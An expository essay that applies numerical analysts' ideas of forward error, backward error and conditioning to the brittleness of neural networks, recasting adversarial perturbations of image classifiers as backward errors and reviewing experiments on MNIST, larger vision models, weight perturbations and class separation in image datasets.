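# Conditioning and error amplification as a framework for the brittleness of neural networks

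## Forward error, backward error and condition number

Numerical analysis is the branch of mathematics that studies how to compute answers with limited precision and how far to trust them. Numerical analysts separate two causes of a bad answer. The problem may be sensitive, so that a small change in the data greatly changes the correct answer, whatever the method. Or the method may introduce large errors even when the problem is not sensitive, usually by losing accuracy in an intermediate step. *Conditioning* refers to the sensitivity of the problem, and *stability* to the behaviour of the method.

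The same separation looks useful for neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure fits to examples. Networks are often brittle, meaning that their behaviour changes when the input, the arithmetic, the weights or the training data change in a way that should not matter. An image classifier may switch labels after a change to the pixels too faint to see, and a language model may refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another. When a network gives a bad answer after a trivial change, the task itself may be sensitive to small changes, or the network may have computed an insensitive task badly. Numerical analysts have had exact terms for this distinction since the middle of the twentieth century, and the terms carry over to networks fairly well if we are careful about what counts as the "problem".

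### Two measures of one mistake

Let $f$ be the problem, a function that takes data $x$ to the correct answer $y = f(x)$, and let $\hat y$ be the answer a method returned. The *forward error* is the distance between the returned and correct answers, $\|\hat y - y\|$. Dividing it by $\|y\|$ gives the relative forward error. The double bars denote a norm, a measure of length, usually the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

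The *backward error* measures the same mistake on the input side. It is the smallest change to the data for which the output obtained would be exactly right. Nicholas Higham, in *What Is Backward Error?* (2020), gives the relative version, which amounts to

$$\eta(\hat y) = \min\left\{ \frac{\|\Delta x\|}{\|x\|} : f(x+\Delta x) = \hat y \right\}.$$

The lecture notes *Backward error analysis* give a small example in which a method approximates $f(x) = x^2 + x$ by returning $x$. At $x = 1$ the true answer is 2 and the method returns 1, so the forward error is 1. The backward error is the distance from the original input to the nearest input where $f$ equals 1. There are two such inputs, about 0.618 and −1.618, so the backward error is about 0.382.

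The backward error is infinite when no input would give $\hat y$ exactly, which is common in practice. For example, multiplying a column of $n$ numbers by a row of $n$ numbers gives an $n \times n$ table whose rows are all multiples of one another. A computer rounds each of the $n^2$ entries separately, which almost always breaks that pattern, so no column and row reproduce the computed table exactly.

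The third quantity belongs to the problem alone. The *condition number* is the largest ratio of relative output change to relative input change, for very small perturbations:

$$\kappa(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\ \sup_{\|\Delta x\| \le \epsilon \|x\|} \frac{\|f(x+\Delta x) - f(x)\|}{\epsilon\,\|f(x)\|}.$$

A *perturbation* is a small change to an input, an internal value or a weight, with its size measured in a stated norm. For a smooth function of one variable, the condition number is $|x f'(x)/f(x)|$. A problem is well conditioned if this number is small and ill conditioned if it is large, with no fixed threshold between the two. The number depends on $x$, so the same function can be well conditioned at one input and ill conditioned at another.

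A short argument links the three. By the definition of backward error, $\hat y = f(x + \Delta x)$ for some $\Delta x$ of size $\eta$. So the forward error is simply the amount by which $f$ moves when its input moves by $\Delta x$, and the condition number caps that amount when $\Delta x$ is small. To first order, then,

$$\text{forward error} \;\lesssim\; \text{condition number} \times \text{backward error},$$

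with both errors relative. In decimal terms a condition number of 100 costs up to two digits of accuracy and one of 1,000 costs up to three. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be smaller. As Kellison, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *BEAN*, point out, a large forward error alone does not reveal whether the problem or the program is to blame. The two factors on the right do.

A method is *backward stable* if its backward error is always about as small as the unavoidable uncertainty in the data. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits. The *unit roundoff* $u$ is the largest relative error made by rounding one number to a given format, and a backward error of a few times $u$ is as small as one can reasonably expect. In double precision, the 64-bit format used in most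 scientific computing, $u = 2^{-53}$, about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$.

A larger backward error is acceptable when the data are measured. *Numerical Errors in Quantitative System Analysis With Decision Diagrams* (2025) argues that backward error is the natural measure for empirical data, because measurement noise may be much larger than the rounding error, while forward error suits exact inputs. Neural networks receive both kinds of input, since photographs contain sensor noise and typed prompts do not.

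### One delicate problem and one bad method

Subtracting nearly equal numbers is a simple example of an ill-conditioned problem. The textbook chapter *Problems and conditioning* lists the condition number of $f(x) = x + c$ as $|x|/|x+c|$. For $f(x) = x - 1$ at $x = 1.001$, this is $1.001/0.001 = 1001$. If the input is too large by one part in 10,000, it becomes 1.0011001, and the difference is 0.0011001 instead of 0.001, an error of 10%. The subtraction is exact, so the error comes entirely from the input, and a better program can't remove it.

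Zielinski and Hsu (2026) note in *Synthesizing Backward Error Bounds, Backward* that floating-point subtraction is backward stable, even though its forward error can be very large. The large forward error is due entirely to the condition number.

The opposite case is $f(x) = (1 - \cos x)/x^2$ near zero. The series for the cosine gives $f(x) \approx \tfrac12 - x^2/24$, so at $x = 10^{-8}$ the value is 0.5 to about sixteen digits. The condition number there is roughly $x^2/6$, or $2 \times 10^{-17}$. The problem is therefore extremely well conditioned, and changing the input slightly barely changes the true answer.

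Yet the obvious program returns 0. The true cosine of $10^{-8}$ is $1 - 5 \times 10^{-17}$, and the closest double-precision number to that is exactly 1. The program then computes $1 - 1 = 0$ and divides by $x^2$. The true function is flat over this range, but Leung (2000) showed in *A Wacky Graph of a Simple Looking Function* that the computed value is 0 for every positive $x$ up to about $1.05 \times 10^{-8}$, jumps to 1 just beyond that point, then falls gradually to 1/3 and jumps again. A short teaching program called *double catastrophe* evaluates the formula at $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ and prints 0.917540.

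The answer 0 would be correct only if $x$ were a nonzero multiple of $2\pi$, so its backward error is about 6.28, some 600 million times the input. No input gives the answer 0.917540, because $f$ never exceeds one half, so that answer has no finite backward error.

The cause is an ill-conditioned step in the computation of a well-conditioned problem. When one function feeds another, their condition numbers multiply. At this $x$ the cosine step has a condition number of about $10^{-16}$, and the subtraction from 1 has one of about $2 \times 10^{16}$. Their product is 2, so the composition is well-conditioned. But the rounding happens between the two steps, so the cosine does not damp the rounding error, and the subtraction amplifies it. A relative error of $5 \times 10^{-17}$ is multiplied by $2 \times 10^{16}$ and becomes 1, or 100%. Rewriting $1 - \cos x$ as $2\sin^2(x/2)$ removes the subtraction,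 and the program then returns one half.

Both examples give a badly wrong output. Only the second has a repair, and the forward error would never have revealed that.

### Matrices and the choice of measure

The best-known condition number belongs to a square matrix $A$, and it governs how sensitive the solution of the linear equations $Ax = b$ is:

$$\kappa(A) = \|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\| = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

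The second form holds for the Euclidean norm. The *singular values* $\sigma$ describe how much the matrix stretches vectors. The largest stretching factor is $\sigma_{\max}$, also called the *spectral norm*, and the smallest is $\sigma_{\min}$. The condition number is 1 when the matrix stretches every direction equally, and very large when it nearly flattens some direction but not others, because undoing the flattening magnifies any error in that direction.

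The name goes back to 1948, when Turing, in *Rounding-Off Errors in Matrix Processes*, complained that people used "ill-conditioned" "merely as a term of abuse" and proposed numbers to replace the insult. His example is a pair of equations,

$$1.4x + 0.9y = 2.7, \qquad -0.8x + 1.7y = -1.2.$$

Turing kept the second equation and replaced the first with the second plus one-hundredth of the first:

$$-0.786x + 1.709y = -1.173, \qquad -0.800x + 1.700y = -1.200.$$

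The two pairs of equations have the same solution, about $x = 1.829$ and $y = 0.155$, but the condition number $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ is about 1.2 for the original pair and about 228 for the new one. Changing −1.173 to −1.172, a difference of less than a tenth of a percent, raises $y$ from 0.155 to 0.181. The new pair's equations describe nearly the same line, and when two lines are nearly parallel, a small shift in either one moves their intersection a long way.

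Turing defined his condition numbers by averaging over random errors in the coefficients, whereas the modern definition uses the worst error of a given size. The difference matters for neural networks because random noise and a deliberately chosen perturbation of the same size can have very different effects.

James Wilkinson developed backward error analysis in the 1950s and 1960s. According to *What Is Backward Error?*, he first used it for computing the zeros of polynomials, though Hammarling and Higham note that people often suppose the idea came from his early work on linear equations. They retell a wartime calculation, described by Wilkinson in 1970, in which he solved twelve equations on a desk machine with ten-digit arithmetic. He lost four leading digits during the calculation, so he expected at most six correct figures. When he substituted the solution back into the equations, he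 was surprised that it satisfied them almost perfectly. In later terms, the backward error was tiny, whatever the forward error was. According to Higham's *Who Invented the Matrix Condition Number?* (2019), John Rice extended the definition of condition number to a wide class of problems in 1966.

All these quantities depend on how one measures size, which involves two main choices. One is between relative and absolute measures. An absolute condition number compares distances without dividing by $\|x\|$ or $\|f(x)\|$. For $x - 1$ it is 1 everywhere, while the relative condition number is 1001 at $x = 1.001$. Numerical analysts mostly prefer relative measures because, as *Rectangular Multispectral Perturbation Theory* (2026) explains, floating-point arithmetic introduces relative errors. Work on image classifiers mostly uses absolute measures, such as a fixed number of brightness levels per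 pixel. Condition numbers below are relative unless called absolute.

The other choice is between *normwise* measurement, which takes the overall length of a perturbation, and *componentwise* measurement, which takes each entry relative to its own size. The two can give very different results. A reader's comment under Higham's *What Is a Condition Number?* gives the example of the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and $10^{-10}$. Its normwise condition number is $10^{10}$, yet solving equations with it takes two separate divisions, each about as accurate as its data. The condition number is so large because normwise measurement allows perturbations that are small compared with 1 but large compared with the entry $10^{-10}$. *A Survey of Componentwise Perturbation Theory* (Higham, 1994) explains more generally that norms cannot reflect the scaling or sparsity of a problem, so normwise bounds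 can be needlessly weak.

### From one point to a region

For a function with many inputs and outputs, the derivative becomes the *Jacobian* $J(x)$, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at one point. Its norm is the absolute condition number, and the relative one is

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\|x\|\,\|J(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

That covers perturbations too small to leave the neighbourhood of $x$. To cover larger ones, machine-learning researchers use the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over a region $\Omega$:

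$$L(f,\Omega) = \sup_{x_1 \ne x_2 \in \Omega} \frac{\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|}{\|x_1 - x_2\|}.$$

A Lipschitz constant is global if the region is the whole input space and local if the region is a neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood shrinks to a point, the local Lipschitz constant of a smooth function approaches the norm of the Jacobian there. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) uses the fact that the global constant is the supremum of the Jacobian norm over the whole input space. On a smaller region, the same equality requires the region to be convex, so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

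A function's Lipschitz constant can depend heavily on the region considered. The square root has an absolute Lipschitz constant of 1/2 on the interval from 1 to 2, but an infinite one on the interval from 0 to 1, because its slope is unbounded near zero. Its relative condition number is 1/2 at every positive input. A function can therefore have a huge global Lipschitz constant and still be well conditioned at every input used in practice.

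### What a neural network computes

A network is a chain of layers. In the networks that *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) analyses, each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector and then applies a simple piecewise linear function to the result. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear too, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the Jacobian matrix across its linear regions. The Jacobian does not exist at the boundaries where the slope changes, but this doesn't affect the maximum.

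The Jacobian of the whole chain is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and its norm is at most the product of their norms. The *amplification factor* of a layer or step is the ratio of a perturbation's size after it to the size before it. Over many repeated steps, amplification can be summarized by the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average logarithmic rate at which nearby states separate per step. A positive exponent means they separate exponentially. For example, an amplification factor of 1.1 per step gives an exponent of about 0.095, and a hundred steps multiply the original gap by nearly 14,000.

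Zielinski and Hsu show that two backward stable programs run in sequence are not always backward stable as a whole. The second program's output is exact for some value close to the one it received, but the first function may have no input near the original that produces that value. So even if every layer of a neural network has a small backward error, the network as a whole may not.

A classifier's last layer produces *logits*, the raw scores for each class, and the classifier reports the class with the highest score. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Nair proved that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, so it never enlarges a perturbation. With two classes, its sensitivity is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. This is 0.5 at an even split and about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.99.

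Picking the highest logit is different, because a small change in the logits can switch the label. The *margin* is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest, and a *near-tie* is a margin close to zero. If the top two logits are 4.1 and 4.0, moving each by a little over 0.05 can change the label. If they are 12 and 4, each would have to move by more than 4. Whether a perturbation changes the label therefore depends on the margin as well as the condition number, which describes how much the logits move.

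A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector of numbers, called its *embedding*, and passes the vectors through its layers to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary. A program then picks the token with the highest logit, or draws one at random using the softmax probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If two tokens are nearly tied for the highest logit, a small error can change which one is picked, and this changes the input to every later step. The smallest possible change to a prompt is to alter one token, so the output has derivatives with respect to the embeddings but not with respect to the tokens themselves.

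Forward and backward error are unrelated to the forward and backward passes of machine learning. The *forward pass* computes a network's output from its input, and the *backward pass* computes the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights. The backward perturbations in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Perturbed Forward-Backward Passes* (2026) are errors that enter during the gradient computation.

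For a network, there are two sensible choices of the problem $f$. If $f$ is the function that the trained weights define in exact arithmetic, the method is the program that evaluates it on a real chip, and the errors are rounding errors. If $f$ is the task itself, such as giving each picture the label a careful person would give it, the method is the network. The backward error of a mislabelled picture, in the usual sense, is then the smallest change to the picture after which a careful person would give it the label that the network gave the original.

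## Adversarial perturbations as backward errors

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, such as a faint change to a picture's pixels, chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis* that finding the smallest such change has the same form as computing a backward error.

Take $f$ to be the trained network itself, evaluated in exact arithmetic, and let $x$ be a picture that it labels correctly. Fix an unwanted output $\hat y$, such as a set of logits in which "8" beats "7", and look for

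$$\min\{\|\Delta x\| : f(x+\Delta x) = \hat y\}.$$

Dividing this by $\|x\|$ gives the relative backward error of $\hat y$. In rounding-error analysis, $\hat y$ is the output of a program meant to compute $f(x)$, whereas here an attacker chooses $\hat y$ and no computation has gone wrong.

The attacker usually doesn't care about the exact logits, as long as the target class scores highest. The backward error of a wrong *label* is therefore the smallest backward error over all outputs in which that label scores highest. It is finite if the network gives that label to at least one image, because the attacker could change $x$ into that image.

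The minimisation predates 2021. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, trace it to the paper in which Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples. Restating the minimisation in terms of backward error adds the tools that numerical analysts use alongside it, mainly the condition number and componentwise measures of perturbation.

Treating an adversarial perturbation as a backward error also reverses the usual interpretation of its size. In numerical analysis, a computed result is acceptable if its backward error is within the data's uncertainty, as Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*. For a wrong label, however, a larger backward error is better because it means the network is more robust. The usual criterion would accept "8" as the label for a picture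 of a 7 because the network outputs exactly "8" for a nearly identical picture, which is the very behavior people object to in adversarial examples.

The rule that forward error is at most condition number times backward error still holds to first order, but we now use it the other way round:

$$\text{relative size of the perturbation} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\text{relative output change needed}}{\text{condition number}}.$$

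A small condition number therefore means the attacker has to make a larger change. This is an estimate for small perturbations, but a guaranteed radius requires a bound that holds over a whole region, such as a Lipschitz constant.

Backward error was useful because it separated a sensitive problem from a bad method. Treating the network as the exact function also removes this distinction. A short perturbation may mean that the picture is ambiguous or that the network handles a clear picture badly, and its length can't be used to tell which.

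### The smallest change, to first order

The label itself jumps, so the calculation uses the logits. For a small perturbation, $f(x+\Delta x) \approx f(x) + J\,\Delta x$, where $J$ is the Jacobian at $x$. If the logits must change by $\Delta y = \hat y - f(x)$, the perturbation has to satisfy

$$J\,\Delta x = \Delta y.$$

For a network that reads a digit from 784 pixels and returns ten logits, this is ten equations in 784 unknowns, which normally have infinitely many solutions. To find the shortest, split $\Delta x$ into a combination of the rows of $J$ and a part perpendicular to all of them. To first order, the perpendicular part changes no logit and only adds length, so the shortest solution leaves it out. That means $\Delta x = J^{\mathsf T} v$ for some vector $v$ of ten numbers. Substituting this gives $JJ^{\mathsf T} v = \Delta y$, and hence

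$$\Delta x = J^{\mathsf T}(JJ^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\Delta y = J^{\dagger}\Delta y, \qquad \|\Delta x\|^2 = \Delta y^{\mathsf T}(JJ^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\Delta y.$$

The matrix $J^{\dagger}$ is the *pseudoinverse* of $J$. The middle expression requires the rows of $J$ to be linearly independent, since otherwise $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ has no inverse.

Output changes of equal length can require input perturbations of very different sizes. A change $\Delta y$ in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most requires a perturbation of size $\|\Delta y\|/\sigma_{\max}$, while one in the direction that it stretches least requires $\|\Delta y\|/\sigma_{\min}$. So the wrong output closest to the current logits does not always require the smallest perturbation, as Tondi and colleagues illustrate. The attacker therefore also has to minimise the perturbation size over all values of $\Delta y$ that put the target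 logit on top. Standard solvers can do this because the squared size is quadratic in $\Delta y$ and the constraints are linear.

With two classes and linear logits, the answer is exact. The margin is then $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights. Suppose that $w = (3, 4)$ and the margin is 1. The attacker has to bring the margin down to zero, so $J$ is the single row $(3, 4)$, $JJ^{\mathsf T} = 25$ and $\Delta y = -1$. The formula gives

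$$\Delta x = -\tfrac{1}{25}(3, 4) = (-0.12, -0.16),$$

which has length 0.2. This lowers the margin by $3 \times 0.12 + 4 \times 0.16 = 1$, as required. In general the distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the length of the weight difference, here $1/5$.

A step of the same length along $(4, -3)$ would leave the margin at 1. With more inputs, directions that barely change the margin become much more common. With 784 inputs and a weight difference still of length 5, a random step of length 0.2 would typically change the margin by about $1/\sqrt{784}$, or 1/28, while the chosen step would change it by 1. This is why a label can stay the same under random noise but flip under a chosen perturbation of the same size.

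The answer also depends on how we measure the perturbation's size. If every coordinate may change by up to the same amount $\epsilon$, the attacker needs $3\epsilon + 4\epsilon = 1$, so $\epsilon$ is about 0.143. If each coordinate may change only by a fraction of its own value and $x = (1, 0)$, the second coordinate stays at zero and the first must fall by a third.

The linear formula has a counterpart for deep networks whose last layer is linear. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) proves that a successful perturbation must be at least as long as the margin divided by the product of two quantities: the size of the difference between the two classes' last-layer weights, and the largest Jacobian norm of the earlier layers in a ball around the input.

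### Why one step is not enough

The Jacobian gives the network's slope at one point, and the slope may be quite different where the label changes. For example, suppose the input is $x = 0.5$ and the margin is $m(x) = 1 - x^2$. The decision boundary is at $x = 1$, a distance of 0.5. The margin at the input is 0.75 and the slope is −1, so the linear formula gives a distance of 0.75 and lands at 1.25, past the boundary. Recomputing the slope there and stepping again gives 1.025, and a third step gives 1.0003.

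In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) describe two algorithms from the 2021 report in detail. This is Desmond Higham, not Nicholas Higham, whose definition of backward error appeared earlier. The first algorithm computes the pseudoinverse step once and looks for the shortest move in that direction that produces the target label. The second solves the linear problem, takes a tenth of the proposed step, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. Each time it minimises the total change from the original picture, so it can undo wasteful earlier moves. It also keeps every pixel between black and white, unlike the plain pseudoinverse formula. About thirty rounds were enough for the best performance and produced significantly smaller perturbations than a single step.

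According to the abstract of *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*, these attacks are optimal by construction and therefore smaller than those from existing gradient-based methods. The pseudoinverse formula is optimal for the linearised problem, but a sequence of local steps on a curved function may stop at a crossing other than the nearest one.

The perturbation an attack finds is only an upper limit on the backward error, because a better search may find a smaller one, and this matters in practice. In a later paper, *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022) tested an attack that starts with first-order steps and then adds second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. They attacked 500 handwritten digits on a small convolutional network, a kind that scans a picture with small filters. On the ordinarily trained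 version, their median perturbation had length 1.22, against 1.24 for the best rival attack, ALMA. On two versions trained to resist attacks, ALMA found the shorter perturbations, with medians of 2.48 against 2.53 on one and 1.44 against 1.55 on the other.

### A test on handwritten digits

If the translation is useful, images with a large condition number should need smaller adversarial perturbations. Beerens and Higham tested this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their main network had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and ten outputs, and labelled 97% of the test images correctly.

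The experiments included both normwise and componentwise attacks on images of handwriting. A normwise attack leaves a faint smear across the background. A componentwise attack can't change a background pixel whose value is zero, so it alters only the pen strokes, and the result can look as if it was written with a blotchy pen.

The choice of measure affected which wrong label was nearest. For pictures of a 9, the smallest normwise perturbation changed the label to 7 in 42% of cases and to 4 in 23%. The componentwise attack that minimises overall length changed it to 7 in 24% of cases and to 4 in 63%. Beerens and Higham's explanation is that removing ink from the top of a 9's loop leaves one of the common ways of writing a 4.

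For the test itself, they took 1,000 images that the network labelled correctly, searched for the smallest successful perturbation of each, and compared its size with the condition number at that image. The normwise condition number was the relative one from the previous section, $\|J\|\,\|x\|/\|f(x)\|$. The componentwise version was

$$\mu_\infty(x) = \frac{\big\|\,|J|\,|x|\,\big\|_\infty}{\|f(x)\|_\infty},$$

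where $|J|$ and $|x|$ have all their entries made positive and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ picks out the largest entry in absolute value.

| Condition number | Size of the smallest perturbation found | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Normwise | Relative overall length | −0.52 |
| Componentwise | Largest relative change to any pixel | −0.33 |
| Componentwise | Relative overall length, background fixed | −0.34 |

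The correlations have the predicted signs but are weak. A correlation of −0.52 means a straight-line fit on the condition number accounts for about 27% of the variation in perturbation size, and the componentwise correlations correspond to only 11 or 12%. Beerens and Higham suggest that the componentwise correlations are weaker because those perturbations are larger, which makes the linear approximation less accurate.

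Another likely reason for the weak correlations is that the condition number uses the Jacobian's largest stretching factor, while the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label may lie in another direction. The condition number also doesn't include the margin. In the linear example, raising the margin from 1 to 2 doubles the distance to the boundary but doesn't change the Jacobian.

In Beerens and Higham's experiments, a realistic attack was very likely to exist for any input. They therefore treat the condition number as a possible measure of *relative* sensitivity, which may help rank images by vulnerability but does not identify safe ones.

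They also tried the attacks on a convolutional network with 99% accuracy. Fooling it took larger normwise perturbations than fooling the simpler networks, but most images were just as vulnerable to the componentwise attack. A network can therefore look more robust under one measure without being much more robust under another.

### Adding a constant to every logit

A more basic objection to using the relative condition number for a classifier is that it changes when the same constant is added to every logit, even though this changes no decision on any input. Suppose the two logits are 1 and 0, and adding 100 to both biases in the last layer makes them 101 and 100. The Jacobian, the margin, the softmax probabilities, the label and the smallest successful perturbation all stay the same. But $\|f(x)\|$ rises from 1 to about 142, so the relative condition number becomes about 142 times smaller,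 and the network counts as far better conditioned.

The edit can also change how the condition number ranks pictures, because it doesn't rescale every picture's condition number by the same factor. With a large enough constant, $\|f(x)\|$ is nearly the same for all pictures, and the condition number ranks them by $\|J\|\,\|x\|$ alone. So the correlation of −0.52 depends partly on the overall level of the logits. Ordinary training does little to fix that level, because softmax probabilities, and therefore the usual loss, depend only on differences between logits.

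The absolute condition number $\|J\|$ avoids this problem, but it doubles when every logit is doubled, although again no label changes. The relative condition number stays the same because $\|f(x)\|$ doubles as well.

The margin gives a measure that passes both tests. For the top class and one rival, let $m(x)$ be the difference between their logits and take the relative condition number of $m$:

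$$\kappa_m(x) = \frac{\|x\|\,\|\nabla m(x)\|}{|m(x)|}.$$

Here $\nabla m$ is the gradient of $m$, the vector of its partial derivatives. Adding a constant to every logit does not change $m$, and doubling the logits doubles both the numerator and the denominator of $\kappa_m$, so neither operation changes $\kappa_m$. In the linear example, if $x$ has length 1, then $\kappa_m = 1 \times 5/1 = 5$, and the relative distance to the boundary is $1/5$. For a linear margin, this distance is exactly $1/\kappa_m$, and for a deep network $1/\kappa_m$ is its first-order estimate. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own $\kappa_m$, and the largest corresponds to the nearest boundary, to first order.

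Similarly, the reciprocal of a matrix's condition number is the relative distance, in the spectral norm, to the nearest matrix that has no inverse. Turing's second pair of equations had a condition number of about 228, so changing the matrix by about 0.4% can make the two lines parallel.

The objection applies only to the condition number. The attacks depend on differences between logits, so a constant added to every logit cancels. Beuzeville and colleagues wrote their 2022 constraints directly in terms of these differences.

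### Larger networks and changes to the weights

Tondi and colleagues derived the same minimum-norm step without using the term backward error, and they tested it on image classifiers much larger than the network with 100 hidden units. One was a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. It classified images into 2,000 ImageNet classes with 66% accuracy. They assigned a random wrong label as the target for each of 200 correctly labelled images. The attack reached the target for 99% of the images, with about 27 updates on average.

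A larger step size cut the average number of updates to about 12 and raised the success rate to 100%, but the reported distortion grew about elevenfold. So the linear approximation is still useful at this scale, but only over short distances.

Tondi and colleagues also attacked a network that identifies which of 20 kinds of object appear in a photograph. This is closer to the original definition of backward error, because the attacker has to produce a complete pattern of 20 yes-or-no answers. The attack succeeded in 95% of cases when it had to change five randomly chosen answers and leave the other fifteen alone, but in 26% when it had to reverse all 20, even with a budget of 2,000 updates. Some patterns are evidently much further away than others. After many updates the Jacobian occasionally lost full rank, and the attack failed because the linear equations no longer had a solution for every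 output change. These experiments measured how often the attack succeeds and how much computation it needs, so they do not show whether a condition number would rank the images correctly on networks of this size.

The perturbed data need not be the input. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, hold the input fixed and look for the smallest change to one layer's weight matrix that produces a chosen output. If the layer receives a vector $z$ and its result has to change by $d$, the smallest weight change is

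$$\Delta W = \frac{d\,z^{\mathsf T}}{\|z\|^2}, \qquad \|\Delta W\|_F = \frac{\|d\|}{\|z\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the pseudoinverse formula again, with $z$ in place of the Jacobian. To find $d$, Evans and Tanner work backwards from the chosen output through the later layers, so the exact formula needs those layers to be invertible near the point in question.

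They tested the prediction on a five-layer network that sorted points in the plane into four classes. The predicted minimum weight change needed to flip the class was 0.421 for the first layer and about 0.10 for each of the last two. They then retrained one layer at a time, with a penalty on large weight changes, to look for the smallest change that would flip the class. The smallest successful change was 0.110 in the fourth layer, against a prediction of 0.104, and 0.112 in the fifth, against 0.105. No change smaller than the predicted minimum flipped the class in any layer.

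The later layers of a language model are not invertible in this way, so for the model Phi-2, Evans and Tanner replaced the exact inverse with the pseudoinverse of the later layers' Jacobian. The estimate showed that later layers, such as layer 30, were more sensitive to weight changes than earlier ones. They also used it to estimate how far they could compress the model by lowering the rank of a weight matrix, which discards the directions that the matrix stretches least. On the samples they tried, the estimate suggested that the rank could fall from 2,560 to about 1,900 before any output changed, while a more cautious bound based on a Lipschitz constant allowed a reduction only to about 2,100. Evans and Tanner describe the linearised estimate as a tool for sensitivity analysis and not a formal certificate, since it has the same weakness as the single pseudoinverse step on images of relying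 on the Jacobian at one point.

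## Is the task sensitive, or only the network?

To tell an ambiguous picture from a clear one that the network handles badly, we have to take the task itself as the problem and the trained network as the method. The argument then has four steps:

1. The task has an ideal function, which gives the right answer to every input.
2. If some accurate function for the task barely changes under small perturbations, the task is well conditioned.
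3. A network that is brittle on a well-conditioned task is an unstable method, like the program that returned 0 for $(1-\cos x)/x^2$, and a better method exists.
4. If every accurate function is sensitive, the task is ill conditioned, and no training can remove the brittleness without giving up accuracy.

Step 3 shows only that a better function exists. That function may be too complicated for a network of the available size, or there may be too little data to learn it. In some cases, no algorithm can compute it.

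### What the ideal function would be

The ideal function for a labelling task can't be continuous. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) point out in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* that a function that decides whether a picture contains a cat has to jump from no to yes somewhere. The task can still be well conditioned if the jumps fall where no real pictures lie. So the useful measure is the distance from a real input to the nearest input with a different right answer. The task is well conditioned for perturbations shorter than that distance.

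Even for labels, the ideal function is partly a matter of choice. When classes overlap, so that the same scrawl is sometimes a 4 and sometimes a 9, predicting the more probable label is most accurate, and a function that always does so is a *Bayes-optimal classifier*. But accuracy doesn't determine the labels of inputs that never occur, such as those in the empty region between two classes, and those labels affect robustness. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) gives each input in the empty region the label of the nearest class. The resulting classifier has the highest possible accuracy, and no equally accurate classifier is more robust everywhere, although some are more robust in particular regions.

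This question is much harder to answer for open-ended behaviour. A request for a poem has many good answers, so a model that switches from one good poem to another changes its output a lot without making a mistake. We could let $f(x)$ be the set of acceptable answers and count only outputs outside the set as errors, but someone would have to specify that set for every prompt, and people disagree about what belongs in it. There is also no agreed distance between prompts. The size of an edit is a poor measure, because deleting the word "not" should change the answer and a complete paraphrase shouldn't. The argument works best on narrower questions, such as whether two wordings of one request should get the same decision. Most of the evidence about it comes from images.

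### How far apart the classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart differently labelled pictures are in four standard image sets. The distance between two pictures is the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Image set | Usual attack size | Closest training pair with different labels | Closest test and training pair with different labels |
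|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every dataset, the gap between classes is more than twice the attack size, so an attacker can't change a picture enough to make it as close to a picture from another class as it is to the original. Yang and colleagues had to leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures, including three of the 73,257 training pictures in SVHN.

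They then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart. For two classes $X^+$ and $X^-$, it is the sign of

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, X^-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r}.$$

For a picture $x$ in $X^+$, the first distance is at least $2r$ and the second is zero, so $f(x) \ge 1$. A perturbation shorter than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so it changes $f$ by less than 1 and $f$ stays positive. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is about 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

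### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had argued the opposite in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They proved that the two goals conflict in a simple setting where one feature nearly always matches the label and many others are slightly higher on average in one class than in the other.

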